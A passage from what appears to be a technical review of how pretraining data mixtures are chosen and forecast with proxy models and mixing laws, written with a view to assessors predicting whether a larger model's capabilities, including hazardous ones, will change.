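|---|---|---|
| Size of the proxies | At least 15M parameters (they used 30M) | Rank correlation with target models of about 0.90, against 0.73 for 1M proxies |
| Number of runs | 3(*m* + 1) for *m* domains | Further runs brought almost no gain, for 6 to 24 domains |
| Which mixtures to try | Random ones centered on the natural sizes | 0.765, against 0.797 when centered on a weak mixture |
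| Formula | The exponential law | Best fit to held-out mixtures from 75 runs upward |
| What to fit | A separate formula for each task | 0.765, against 0.774 for one formula for the average |
| Where to limit repetition | Only in the final search | 0.765, against 0.786 when the proxies' mixtures obey the limit too |
| How to search | Exact solution, with a penalty for departing from the natural sizes | Better than the exact solution alone |

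RegMix's proxies nominally had one million parameters, but Chen and colleagues inspected the public code and found that the "1M" models had closer to 15 million. Liu and colleagues left out of their count the embedding parameters (the table that turns each token into numbers), which make up most of a very small model. This probably explains much of the difference between the two counts. RegMix therefore conflicts less with the finding on proxy size than it first appears, and a developer who trained proxies with only one million parameters in total would get unreliable rankings.

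The results on formulas help explain why RegMix needed so many runs. A formula that starts with roughly the right shape needs less data than a model that has to learn it. In the Olmix tests, the exponential law was already the best choice at 75 runs, whereas LightGBM still fitted poorly with 118.

Once Chen and colleagues had a fitted formula *fᵢ* for each of the *n* tasks, they chose the mixture *p* that minimizes

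$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(p) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

The first term is the average predicted score. The second is a penalty, scaled by *λ*, that grows as *p* moves away from *p₀*, the mixture in which each domain's share is proportional to its size. The constraint allows at most *k* passes over each domain's data, where *Nⱼ* is the number of tokens available in domain *j* and *R* is the length of the run.

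The limit strongly affects the recommended mixture. As Chen and colleagues relaxed it, the share of web pages about software development rose steadily and the share of literature fell. They conclude that literature had been included mostly because there was too little of the more useful text. A domain's large share is therefore weak evidence that the developer considered it valuable.

The need for a penalty is more surprising, because the exact solution without one has the best predicted score by construction. But models trained on that mixture did worse than models trained on one chosen with the penalty. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise in the fit and in the transfer from small models to large ones. A search for the lowest predicted loss will tend to pick mixtures whose predicted loss is too low by chance, so the forecast for a recommended mixture is likely to be too optimistic.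 This bias applies to the tasks the developer optimized. Prediction errors on a virology test that played no part in the search would be less likely to lean in one direction.

*Olmix* also handles changes to the list of domains, which earlier methods ignored. Developers keep adding, removing and rewriting datasets or splitting them into topics, and repeating the whole search after each change takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues instead freeze the ratios among the unaffected domains and treat them as a single domain. Suppose three domains have shares of 25, 25 and 50 percent, and the developer adds a fourth. The new search covers only two shares, one for the three old domains combined and one for the new domain. If these come out at 40 and 60 percent, the full mixture is 10, 10, 20 and 60 percent.

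This shortcut needed 216 small runs over five changes that took the corpus from 24 to 64 domains, compared with 832 for repeating the full search. The resulting mixture improved on natural proportions by 11.6 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for the full search. The shortcut works less well when old and new domains affect the same tasks. When Chen and colleagues added code files, for example, they also had to recompute the share of web pages about software development. If a developer freezes the ratios, an outsider can calculate the new mixture from the old one and the new domain's share.

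Unlike DoReMi, Olmix makes a separate forecast for each task. With 118 runs, the correlation between predicted and actual scores on held-out mixtures was about 0.8. The forecasts are for models of 30 million parameters. A developer could reuse these small models for a new test by scoring them on it and fitting one more formula, which would predict the effect of any mixture of the same domains on that test without further training.

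### Newer search methods

Most newer methods are designed to get more information from fewer training runs. ADMIRE-BayesOpt, which Chen and colleagues include in their comparison, uses Bayesian optimization to choose the next mixture based on the results so far. It relies on a Gaussian process, a type of regression that gives an uncertainty for every prediction. The developer uses this uncertainty mainly to guide the search, but it would also be valuable to an assessor. CLIMB, a method from 2025, also works in rounds and samples more mixtures from regions that look promising.

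Belenki and colleagues train one "expert" model on each domain alone and average the experts' predictions, weighted by each domain's share of a candidate mixture. If a code expert gives the next token a probability of 0.6 and a web expert gives it 0.1, the weighted average for a mixture of 20 percent code and 80 percent web text is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, a loss of 1.61 on that token. This loss isn't expected to equal that of a model trained on the mixture, but adding it as an input to the regression raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.95 for linear regression and from 0.81 to 0.95 for boosted trees, the family that LightGBM belongs to.

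*Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages the models' parameters instead of their predictions. Its method, DeMix, starts from one base model, trains a copy on each dataset together with general text, and merges the copies in the proportions of the candidate mixture. Each merged model serves as a proxy, and making one takes almost no compute. The paper compares these proxies with 96 reference models, each trained on a different mixture for 50 billion tokens. Using about 210 billion training tokens in total, the merged proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference models. Ordinary proxies needed 1,344 billion tokens to do as well.

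*FastMix* (Tan, Wu et al., 2026) returns to DoReMi's idea of adjusting the shares while a single proxy trains. It raises a domain's share when a training step on that domain also lowers the loss on a chosen validation set. The search took 1.3 GPU-hours, about 550 times less than RegMix, and its mixture gave a better average score on 14 benchmarks. But FastMix cannot forecast how other mixtures would perform, because training one proxy does not produce a set of mixtures and scores to fit a formula to. If developers adopt it to save compute, they will have less evidence to share with an assessor than if they had used RegMix or Olmix.

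Held and colleagues estimate the value of data without training proxy models. They had a large language model read 256 documents from each source and grade how useful each document would be for a given benchmark. Across the fixed mixtures in their study, a mixture's average grade correlated with the performance of models trained on it, on every benchmark and at every model size. The study had only a few fixed mixtures, and a correlation doesn't give a predicted score. Still, an outsider could apply this method with only the proportions and a small sample of documents.

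### Comparisons with an even mixture

In *Aioli*, Chen and colleagues also tested whether existing methods beat an equal split across domains, which needs no search. They used the same six collections of domains as in their test of the exponential law, allowed each method up to ten extra training runs, and measured average perplexity across the domains.

| Method | Collections on which it beat the even mixture |
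|---|---|
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 |
| Grid search (try ten mixtures, keep the best) | 4 of 6 |
| Exponential data mixing law | 4 of 6 |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 |

Skill-It and DoGE, like DoReMi, adjust the shares during training. Some results were much worse than an even mixture's. On a collection of web pages, code and Wikipedia, DoReMi's perplexity was 6.9 points higher than the even mixture's 41.6. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures mostly to badly estimated constants, as with the exponential law. Their method, Aioli, re-estimates the constants throughout the target model's training run and adjusts the mixture accordingly. It beat the even mixture on all six collections, but by only 0.27 points on average. A developer using Aioli would not know the final proportions until the run was over, so they could not use them to make a forecast beforehand.

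The comparison leaves out RegMix, and its measure, an average that counts every domain equally, favors the even mixture. Held and colleagues found that equal shares did poorly when data was limited. The best of the earlier methods in their study was UniMax, another simple rule that needs no training runs. It makes the shares as equal as a cap on repetition allows. Together the two studies suggest that an elaborate search does not guarantee a better mixture, and that an assessor shouldn't assume a developer's mixture is close to optimal.

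### Ranking mixtures and predicting performance

Suppose proxy models trained on an old and a new mixture have losses of 3.0 and 2.8 on a set of virology passages. The corresponding target models might have losses of 2.0 and 1.9, or 2.0 and 1.5. A developer would choose the new mixture in either case because its loss is lower. But an assessor may consider a drop to 1.9 a minor update and a drop to 1.5 a reason to repeat every test.

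Li and colleagues measured ranking and level separately. The table compares ordinary proxies, each trained on 2 or 12 billion tokens, with the reference models, trained on 50 billion.

| Skill | Tokens per proxy | Rank correlation | Proxy's score relative to the reference model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2 billion | 0.12 | 98% |
| General | 12 billion | 0.54 | 99% |
| Code | 2 billion | 0.60 | 76% |
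| Code | 12 billion | 0.94 | 89% |
| Mathematics | 2 billion | 0.85 | 57% |
| Mathematics | 12 billion | 0.97 | 74% |

In mathematics, the small proxy models ranked the mixtures very well but scored far below the large models they stood in for. On general tasks, they scored close to the large models but ranked the mixtures badly, probably because the proxies' scores barely differed between mixtures. Dangerous capabilities are likely to resemble mathematics more than general tasks, since they are also difficult and depend on specialized text. If so, a small model's score would underestimate the large model's, even if the small models ranked the mixtures very well.

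Rank correlations are also high partly because the mixtures being compared include very bad ones, which are easy to tell from good ones. When Li and colleagues looked only at the best quarter of their reference models, the average correlation for the proxies trained on 12 billion tokens fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Two successive mixtures from the same developer will usually both be good, so an assessor will find them harder to rank.

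To predict a score from a ranking of mixtures, a forecaster needs results from models of the target size. The assessor in the earlier example can start from the March model, whose score is known and whose mixture the developer knows. The assessor can then use the small models to predict whether the score will rise or fall, but estimating by how much requires knowing how much the effect of a mixture grows or shrinks as models get larger.

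## Do results from small models hold for large ones?

Results from small models can predict a larger model's loss in each domain to within a few percent, but in the main published tests the larger model was less than ten times the size of the small ones. The formulas used for these predictions also differ on whether changing the mixture affects a large model as much as a small one. To estimate how much the large model's score will change, an assessor with only small-model results needs to know whether the effects are equal.

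### Extrapolating one variable at a time

Because the exponential law holds for only one model size and token count, Ye and colleagues combined it with separate scaling laws for the length of training and the size of the model. They took 20 mixtures of RedPajama's seven domains and trained four models on each, with 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters, for 30 billion tokens. Their target was a model of one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and they wanted to predict its loss on the Pile. They approached it in three steps:

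1. For each of the 80 small models, they fitted a power law to the loss over the course of training and extended the curve to 100 billion tokens.
2. For each mixture, they fitted a power law to the four extended losses and continued it to one billion parameters.
3. They fitted the exponential law to the 20 losses that resulted, and searched it for the best mixture.

They had also tried to fit size and training length together, as the standard scaling law does, but found the fit unstable.

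The exponential law in the last step is therefore fitted to 20 predicted losses rather than measured ones. Ye and colleagues checked the first two steps separately. A curve fitted to the first 30 billion tokens was off by 0.02 on average when extended to as many as 100 billion. A curve fitted to the three smaller model sizes predicted the loss of the 410-million-parameter models to within 0.003. This second check extended the model size by only a third, whereas the real forecast more than doubled it.

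In the full experiment, the predictions ranked the mixtures correctly but were lower than the actual losses. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the laws for training length and model size, and warn that errors can build up from one step of the prediction to the next. An error that is the same for every mixture doesn't affect a developer's choice of the best one, and it cancels out when an assessor compares two models of the same size. But an assessor who compares the forecast with a fixed danger threshold would overestimate the model's capability.

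The recommended mixture reached the default mixture's final loss after 73 percent of the training steps. Ye and colleagues estimated from the scaling law, without training the longer run, that the default would have needed 48 percent more steps to match the recommended mixture's final loss. The 80 small runs took about five times as much compute as the run they were meant to improve, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The method saves compute only when the target run is far larger, which also requires a longer extrapolation.

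Assuming that mixtures keep their order as models grow, as RegMix does, takes less compute. Ye and colleagues compared the order of their 20 mixtures across model sizes and found that the longest sequence in the same order at every size had 10 mixtures, or 11 when they compared training lengths instead. This test is much stricter than RegMix's rank correlation because it counts a swap between two nearly equal mixtures as a failure. The two results are compatible if experiments on small models can distinguish good mixtures from bad ones but can't rank the good ones.

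### Combining the share with the length of training

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, put a domain's share and the length of training into one formula:

$$L_i = A_i\, r_i^{-a_i}\left(C_i + B_i\, s^{-b_i}\right)$$

Here *rᵢ* is the domain's share, *s* is the number of training steps, and the other five letters are constants for that domain. Because the formula multiplies its two parts, a given increase in the share lowers the loss by the same percentage at any point in training. If *aᵢ* is 0.1, for example, doubling the share lowers the loss by about 7 percent, whether training has covered 10 billion tokens or 100 billion.

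Ge and colleagues trained small models on the Pile and on SlimPajama for about 100 billion tokens, measuring the losses every 5 billion. They fitted the formula to all but the last measurement, and it predicted the last one with an average error below 0.2 percent. This is an easy test because the prediction covers only about 5 percent more training, at a stage when the loss changes little.

They also fitted the formula to four mixtures and predicted the losses for two others. R-squared averaged 0.97 on the Pile and 0.99 on SlimPajama, but was 0.79 in the worst domain. These scores measure how well the formula follows each loss during training, and much of that variation is the ordinary fall in loss that would happen with any mixture.

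The experiments covered shares from 0.07 to 73 percent, including the very small shares that hazardous domains are likely to have. But BiMix uses only a domain's own share, and it did worse in the comparison described earlier from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*. Its error on GitHub code was 2.26 percent, against 0.26 percent for the law that uses all the shares. BiMix also leaves out model size, so it can predict a longer run of the same model but not a larger model.

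### The additive and joint laws

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* covers shares, model size and training tokens in a single formula. Its additive law inserts a term for the mixture into the standard scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_j C_j\, r_j^{\gamma_j}} + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

As before, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constants *Cⱼ* and *γⱼ* describe how much domain *j* helps with the test text. With seven domains, the law has 19 constants for each test text.

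The mixture affects only the second term, and the model's size and token count affect only the last two. The mixture that minimizes the second term is therefore the best one at every scale. Under this law, switching from one mixture to another also changes the loss by the same amount at every scale. If the switch lowers the loss of small models on a set of virology passages by 0.2, it lowers the large model's loss by 0.2 as well.

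The joint law lets the mixture affect the last two terms as well:

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_j C_j\, r_j^{\gamma_j}} + \frac{A(r)}{N^a} + \frac{B(r)}{D^b}$$

$$A(r) = \Big(\sum_j C^A_j r_j\Big)^{\gamma_A} \qquad B(r) = \Big(\sum_j C^B_j r_j\Big)^{\gamma_B}$$

The formula has 33 constants for seven domains. With it, some mixtures can suit small models better and others large ones. In an invented example, mixture X has a mixture term of 0.30 and mixture Y has one of 0.25, but Y has the larger size term. If *a* is one-third, a model a thousand times larger has a size term one-tenth as big. The table shows the sum of the two terms and omits the rest of the formula, which is assumed to be the same for both mixtures.

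| Parameters | Mixture X | Mixture Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90 | 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95 |
| 100 billion | 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36 | 0.25 + 0.07 = 0.32 |

Small models would perform better with mixture X, but the large model would perform better with mixture Y. This reversal is impossible under the additive law because the size term would be the same for both mixtures.

The researchers, from Apple and Sorbonne University, fitted both laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 46 billion tokens of SlimPajama. They used 60 mixtures at the smallest size and 20 at the largest. They tested the laws on 3-billion-parameter models trained on four mixtures and up to 100 billion tokens, and on one 7-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss.

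| Domain | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| GitHub code | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average | 1.39% | 1.30% |

The paper's appendix lists the same figures as errors for the 3-billion-parameter models and gives no errors by domain for the larger model. The figures may therefore describe forecasts for models only about twice the size of the largest ones used in the fit.

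The errors are small for web pages, which all the models see in large amounts, and larger for specialized text. On code, a 1.17 percent error in a loss of 2.0 is about 0.02, and a 2.51 percent error is 0.05. The smaller error is about as large as a year's fall in OpenAI's loss on its own code before the recent acceleration. The joint law forecast code loss less accurately than the additive law, even though it had fitted code slightly better on the small models, with an error of 0.54 percent against 0.65. On Wikipedia the joint law did much better, so an assessor could not have known in advance which law to trust for a given domain.

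The two averages are too close to settle whether the effect of a mixture changes with scale. A stronger test in the same paper used models that process images as well as text. The researchers fitted the laws to models with fewer than one billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 8 billion. The joint law was more accurate on all three kinds of data. On text, its error was 0.32 percent, compared with 0.51 percent for the additive law. According to the fitted joint law, larger models should get more text, but mixtures chosen with the additive law did about as well as those chosen with the joint law.

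Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, which let the researchers use many points from each run. Developers normally lower the rate during training. In a smaller check with a falling learning rate, both laws predicted results for models of 1.3 billion parameters with an average error below 1 percent.

The range of mixtures is a bigger limitation for an assessor. The paper describes a grid of mixtures in which each of the seven domains has at least 10 percent of the tokens, so no domain can exceed 40 percent. The grid also provides no evidence about shares of 1 percent or less, which matter most for hazardous text.

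### Models with limited capacity

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, derive a law from the idea that domains compete for a model's parameters. As in the exponential law for test text of unknown composition, they assume that the data consists of hidden domains. If a model devotes capacity *mᵢ* to hidden domain *i*, its loss there is

$$\ell_i = C_i + \frac{A_i}{m_i^{a_i}}$$

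Training minimizes the average of these losses, weighted by each domain's share of the training text, while the capacities can add up to no more than the model's total, *M*. Capacity therefore goes wherever it lowers the weighted average most. A domain with a larger share gets more of it, but each further increase helps less. Solving this problem approximately gives the law:

$$L = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{\left(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\right)^{\alpha_i} M^{\beta_i}}$$

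Here *tᵢⱼ* is the fraction of dataset *j* that belongs to hidden domain *i*, so the sum in parentheses is that domain's total share of the training text. The other letters are constants to fit.

Unlike the additive law, this law multiplies share and size, so it predicts that changing the mixture affects loss less in larger models. Suppose that the test text belongs to a single hidden domain with a *β* of 0.3, and that the target model is 100 times larger than the proxies. For any mixture, the target's reducible loss is then about a quarter of the proxies'. If a new mixture lowers the proxies' loss by 0.20, it lowers the target's by only about 0.05, whereas the additive law would predict 0.20.

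The best mixture changes with size only if the exponents *βᵢ* differ. If they were all equal, changing *M* would scale every term in the sum by the same factor, and the best proportions would not change. Li and colleagues tested a small, a medium and a large model with a fixed mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The improvement from small to large was about 2.4 times the improvement from small to medium for mathematics and about 4.3 times for knowledge, so knowledge gained relatively more from the last increase in size. They conclude that larger models divide their capacity differently. Their argument assumes that the two kinds of text have similar exponents, though, and different exponents could also explain the result.

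The derivation also assumes that the hidden domains' shares differ only slightly between mixtures. That may hold when a developer makes small adjustments to a recipe, but an assessor would be most interested in large changes, such as a tripling of biomedical text.

Li and colleagues fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest had 7 billion parameters, with 150 million active. They then used the law to choose a midtraining mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. As model size increased, the mixture chosen using the law contained more general knowledge and less mathematics and code.

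| How they chose the mixture | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| By hand | 49.6% |
| On small models, ignoring size | 51.4% |
| Ye and colleagues' pipeline | 51.9% |
| Additive or joint law, whichever fitted better | 52.6% |
| Capacity-aware law | 53.2% |

All three methods that allow for model size beat the mixture copied from small models, although the capacity-aware law beat the next-best method by only 0.6 points. The choice of training runs also gave this law an advantage. Li and colleagues used most of its runs on the smallest and largest models their compute budget allowed, which they had found gives more accurate forecasts, but spread the other methods' runs evenly across sizes. The scores show that the law can help choose a mixture for a fairly large model, but they don't measure how accurately it predicts that model's loss.

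Other researchers have found that the best mixture depends on scale. Ye and colleagues cite *AutoScale*, a 2024 study by Feiyang Kang and others, among the work in which the ranking of mixtures changed as models or training runs grew. According to Li and colleagues, *AutoScale* assumes that the best proportions change exponentially with model size, so a developer could find them at a few small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones.

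### Why short runs misjudge scarce data

None of the laws so far accounts for repetition. Training on the Olmo 3 mixture went through the mathematical web pages about 4.5 times. A proxy run a thousand times shorter, with the same proportions, would use less than half a percent of those pages, each only once. Increasing the share of mathematics would therefore give the proxy more new text but give the full model more repetitions of the same pages.

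Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested how much this difference distorts the choice of mixture. They combined a large web corpus with one of two scarce sources, either 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles (WikiText) or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts (PubMed). The full training run was about 3.8 billion tokens long. For each of five model sizes, they tried many mixtures at full length to find the one with the lowest loss on the scarce source, then checked whether the same mixture was best in runs one-sixteenth as long.

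For the largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture in full-length runs was 15 percent WikiText, or about five passes over that dataset. In short runs, the best mixture was WikiText alone. This required only two passes over WikiText in a short run, but would have taken 32 at full length.

The remedy is to shrink the scarce dataset along with the run. Dividing the run length *T* and the dataset size *n* by the same number *S* leaves the number of passes unchanged at any share *p*:

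$$\frac{(T/S)\,p}{n/S} = \frac{Tp}{n}$$

When *S* is 16, the short run has about 234 million tokens and uses only 7.3 million distinct tokens of WikiText. If WikiText makes up 15 percent of the run, that is 35 million tokens, or about five passes over the WikiText data, as in the full run.

The errors in the table are the differences between the share of web text chosen using the short runs and the best share for full-length runs. An error of 0.10 means ten percentage points.

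| Parameters | WikiText, no control | WikiText, matched repetition | PubMed, no control | PubMed, matched repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

With WikiText, matching the repetition reduced the error for the largest model from 0.85 to 0.10. But it made results worse for the smallest models, which do best with about 24 passes over the dataset at full length. Zhou and colleagues explain that a sixteenth of the dataset contains too little distinct text for such a small model to learn from.

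Developers can also correct the error by running the search at several lengths without matching the repetition, then extending the trend in the best share. With two lengths, this reduced the largest model's WikiText error to 0.09, but the search used 19 percent as many tokens as the full run instead of 6 percent. With four lengths, the error was 0.014, lower than matched repetition achieved with any number of lengths, but the search used 94 percent as many tokens as the full run. Matching the repetition therefore mainly saves compute.

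In these tests, the short and full runs used models of the same size. Even with repetition matched, a small model is not a reliable guide to a large one, because the best amount of repetition differs between them. At full length, 24 passes over WikiText correspond to a share of about 75 percent for the smallest model and 15 percent for the largest. This is direct evidence that the best mixture changes with size, since Zhou and colleagues searched for it at each size instead of deriving it from a formula.

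The shift also runs in the opposite direction to the one in the capacity-aware law, where the best mixture for larger models had more general knowledge. A likely reason is that larger models memorize repeated text sooner and so gain less from further repetition. If so, an assessor can't tell whether a larger model needs more or less specialized text without knowing how much of it the developer has.

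The table shows errors in proportions, not in losses. A mixture with the wrong proportions can still have close to the lowest loss if loss changes little around the best mixture. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, mixtures with 15 and 20 percent WikiText gave statistically indistinguishable losses.

### How often a model can reuse scarce data

Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the number of passes to existing prediction methods. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, with a law based on more than 2,000 training runs. They trained models of 101 to 805 million parameters on a limited amount of German, French, Swahili, mathematical or other specialized text mixed with abundant general text.

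Their law gives repeated text less credit than fresh text. If the scarce domain has *U* distinct tokens and training passes over it *n* times, its value in fresh tokens is

$$D_{\text{scarce}} = U\left[1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(n-1)/R}\right)\right]$$

The constant *R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If *R* is 10, five passes are worth 4.3 passes of fresh text and 20 passes are worth 9.5, but no number of passes is worth more than 11. The law then adds the general text to get an effective amount of data, and uses that in a modified scaling law:

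$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-p)D + \tau D_{\text{scarce}}$$

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B N^{\delta}}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,b}} + \gamma p$$

Here *p* is the scarce domain's share, and *τ* is the value of one of its tokens relative to a token of general text. The factor *Nᵟ* makes a shortage of data more harmful to larger models, which overfit sooner, meaning that they memorize their training text and predict new text less well. The last term is a penalty that grows with *p*.

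Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes often reached 15 to 20. The usual rule of about four passes comes from experiments that repeated the entire corpus. In a mixture, the general text keeps supplying new material, which delays overfitting. An assessor who assumes that a developer will stop after four passes could therefore underestimate how much of the mixture a small hazardous dataset can usefully make up.

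The best number of passes rises with training length and falls with model size, so the two effects can offset each other when developers train larger models for longer. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share fell from 9.5 percent for models of 101 million parameters to 1.9 percent for models of 539 million. But the larger models also trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares come to roughly 20 passes. In this case, a developer could have copied the number of passes from the small model and been nearly right, but copying the share would have repeated the German text about 100 times.

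Larger models also learned more from the same scarce text. They began to overfit earlier, but their best loss was lower at every amount of training. A larger successor can therefore learn more from an unchanged collection of hazardous documents than the previous model did, even if those documents make up a smaller share of its training data.

The law predicts longer runs better than it predicts larger models. After fitting it to the first half of training, Sedova and colleagues predicted the second half with an R-squared, weighted toward heavily repeated data, of 0.95 for German and 0.88 for mathematics. A law that treats repeated text as fresh scored 0.78 on both. When they instead predicted results for the largest models from the smaller ones, the new law scored 0.65 for German and 0.73 for mathematics, compared with 0.59 and 0.71 for the law that treats repeated text as fresh. Accounting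 for repetition therefore made almost no difference to this forecast for mathematics.

In the median case, a developer following the new law would still waste 26 percent of the training tokens, compared with using the best mixture at every budget. Following the law that ignores repetition would waste 88 percent.

### How far the tests are from frontier models

The largest text-only model on which these studies tested a predicted loss had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 150 billion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations. The 8-billion-parameter models that also process images were trained on up to 160 billion tokens. The capacity-aware law was tested on a 55-billion-parameter model, but that model used only 1.2 billion parameters at a time, and the test compared benchmark scores, not losses.

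Even open models are trained at a much larger scale than the 7-billion-parameter test. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and its pretraining mixture contains 5.9 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as the test used. Developers of frontier models rarely publish either number, but a training run at the regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 16,000 times as much compute as the test. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that would mean roughly 880 billion parameters and 19 trillion tokens, about 126 times as many of each. Frontier models may divide their compute differently, especially if they activate only some of their parameters for each token.

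Over that distance, the choice of formula matters more than the 1 or 2 percent errors in the published tests. With the exponent of 0.3 used earlier, a model 126 times larger would keep only about a quarter of a mixture's effect under the capacity-aware law, but all of it under the additive law. These formulas are also all smooth, so none can represent a domain that small models barely learn and larger ones learn suddenly.

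A developer can shorten the extrapolation by using larger proxy models, and can check the forecast against its previous large models. A known result for the March model provides a baseline, but doesn't show how much of a mixture's effect remains at full size. To measure that, the developer would need at least two large models trained on different mixtures.

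## Does a predicted loss show what a model can do?

To predict a test score from even a perfect loss forecast, a forecaster needs a second formula, fitted to models that have already been tested. This works reasonably well for tests with set answers, provided the training data doesn't change much, but poorly for long tasks that a model can complete in many ways, such as breaking into a computer network.

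### From loss to score

Scores often follow an S-shaped curve. While the loss is high, the model scores near zero, or near the level of guessing on a multiple-choice test. As the loss falls further, the score climbs steeply and then flattens near the top. A common formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(L - m)/w}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *m* is the loss at which the model gets half the questions right, and *w* sets the range of loss over which the score rises. The table uses an invented test with *m* at 0.80 and *w* at 0.05. The last two columns give the score if the actual loss is 2 percent above or below the prediction. The additive and joint laws made errors of about that size on some kinds of specialized text.

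| Predicted loss | Predicted score | Score if loss is 2% higher | Score if loss is 2% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 21% | 34% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 42% | 58% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 67% | 79% |

A small error in the predicted loss matters most in the middle of the curve, where a model is just becoming able to do the task and an assessor probably needs the forecast most. The flat part of the curve can also mislead an assessor, because a small gain there can come just before a large one. On this invented test, reducing the loss from 1.00 to 0.95 raises the score only from 2 to 5 percent, but reducing it further to 0.80 raises the score to 50 percent.

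Li and colleagues combined the two steps into one forecast. They first fitted a curve that predicts each benchmark's accuracy from a combination of validation losses, then fitted their capacity-aware mixture law to that combination. Fitting the law requires a new training run for each mixture. Fitting the curve takes little compute, because every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) provides a loss and a score. But the checkpoints of a single run all share one mixture, so they can't show whether a different mixture would change the curve.

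### Some scores depend on the mixture more than others

Liu and colleagues trained 64 one-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures for RegMix, and the choice of mixture affected some benchmarks more than others. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among these models on six of the 13 benchmarks. The models with the lowest and highest scores can differ from one benchmark to the next.

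| Benchmark | Task | Worst model | Best model | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | Predict the last word of a passage | 18.9% | 33.5% | 14.6 |
| QQP | Judge whether two questions mean the same | 48.0% | 59.7% | 11.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choose a sensible continuation | 33.0% | 43.4% | 10.4 |
| ARC Easy | Answer school science questions | 44.9% | 52.2% | 7.3 |
| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 50.3% | 53.2% | 2.9 |
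| Social IQA | Answer questions about social situations | 32.4% | 33.9% | 1.5 |

Social IQA offers three answers to each question, so guessing scores about 33 percent, and all 64 models scored close to that. They were probably on the flat part of the curve, so their scores don't show that the mixture hardly matters for social reasoning. Similarly, if every small model scores at chance on a virology test, an assessor can't tell which mixture would help a larger one.

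Liu and colleagues also checked which domain's loss best tracked the benchmark scores. For most benchmarks it was Pile-CC, which consists of web pages, though they had expected Wikipedia. The correlation between the Pile-CC loss and the HellaSwag score was close to 1. They suggest that the loss on web pages tracks the scores well because web pages cover so many topics.

The mixture chosen by its predicted loss on web pages had the best average score of the six methods compared, 47.3 percent against 45.1 for the Pile's default mixture. But on MultiRC, a reading test, it scored 51.7 percent and the default scored 54.3. A general loss can fall while a particular skill gets worse, so an assessor needs a loss closely related to the capability in question.

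Even the loss on the most relevant training domain may not show what a model can do. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) kept general Python code at 70 percent of the corpus and varied the rest. On 14 of 27 tasks, the loss responded to the amount of training text devoted to that task. Whether the added text improved code generation depended on what else was in the mixture. The loss on a new source can fall steadily while that source displaces more useful text. A lower loss on biomedical papers is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a model has become better at planning an experiment.

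### When the curve moves

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what changes the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, they found that a shifted power law described the relation well:

$$L_{\text{test}} = K\,(L_{\text{general}} - E_{\text{general}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

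The two *E* terms are the lowest losses a model could reach with that training data, and *K* and *κ* are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one aspect of training at a time. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect on the curve. Replacing the architecture had little effect, even when they swapped a transformer for Mamba, which processes text very differently. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially.

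The table compares three of their transformer models, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and MMLU is a set of exam questions on many academic subjects. The second column is an average over five general corpora.

| Training data | Loss on general text | HellaSwag loss | MMLU loss | Average loss on five tests |
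|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |

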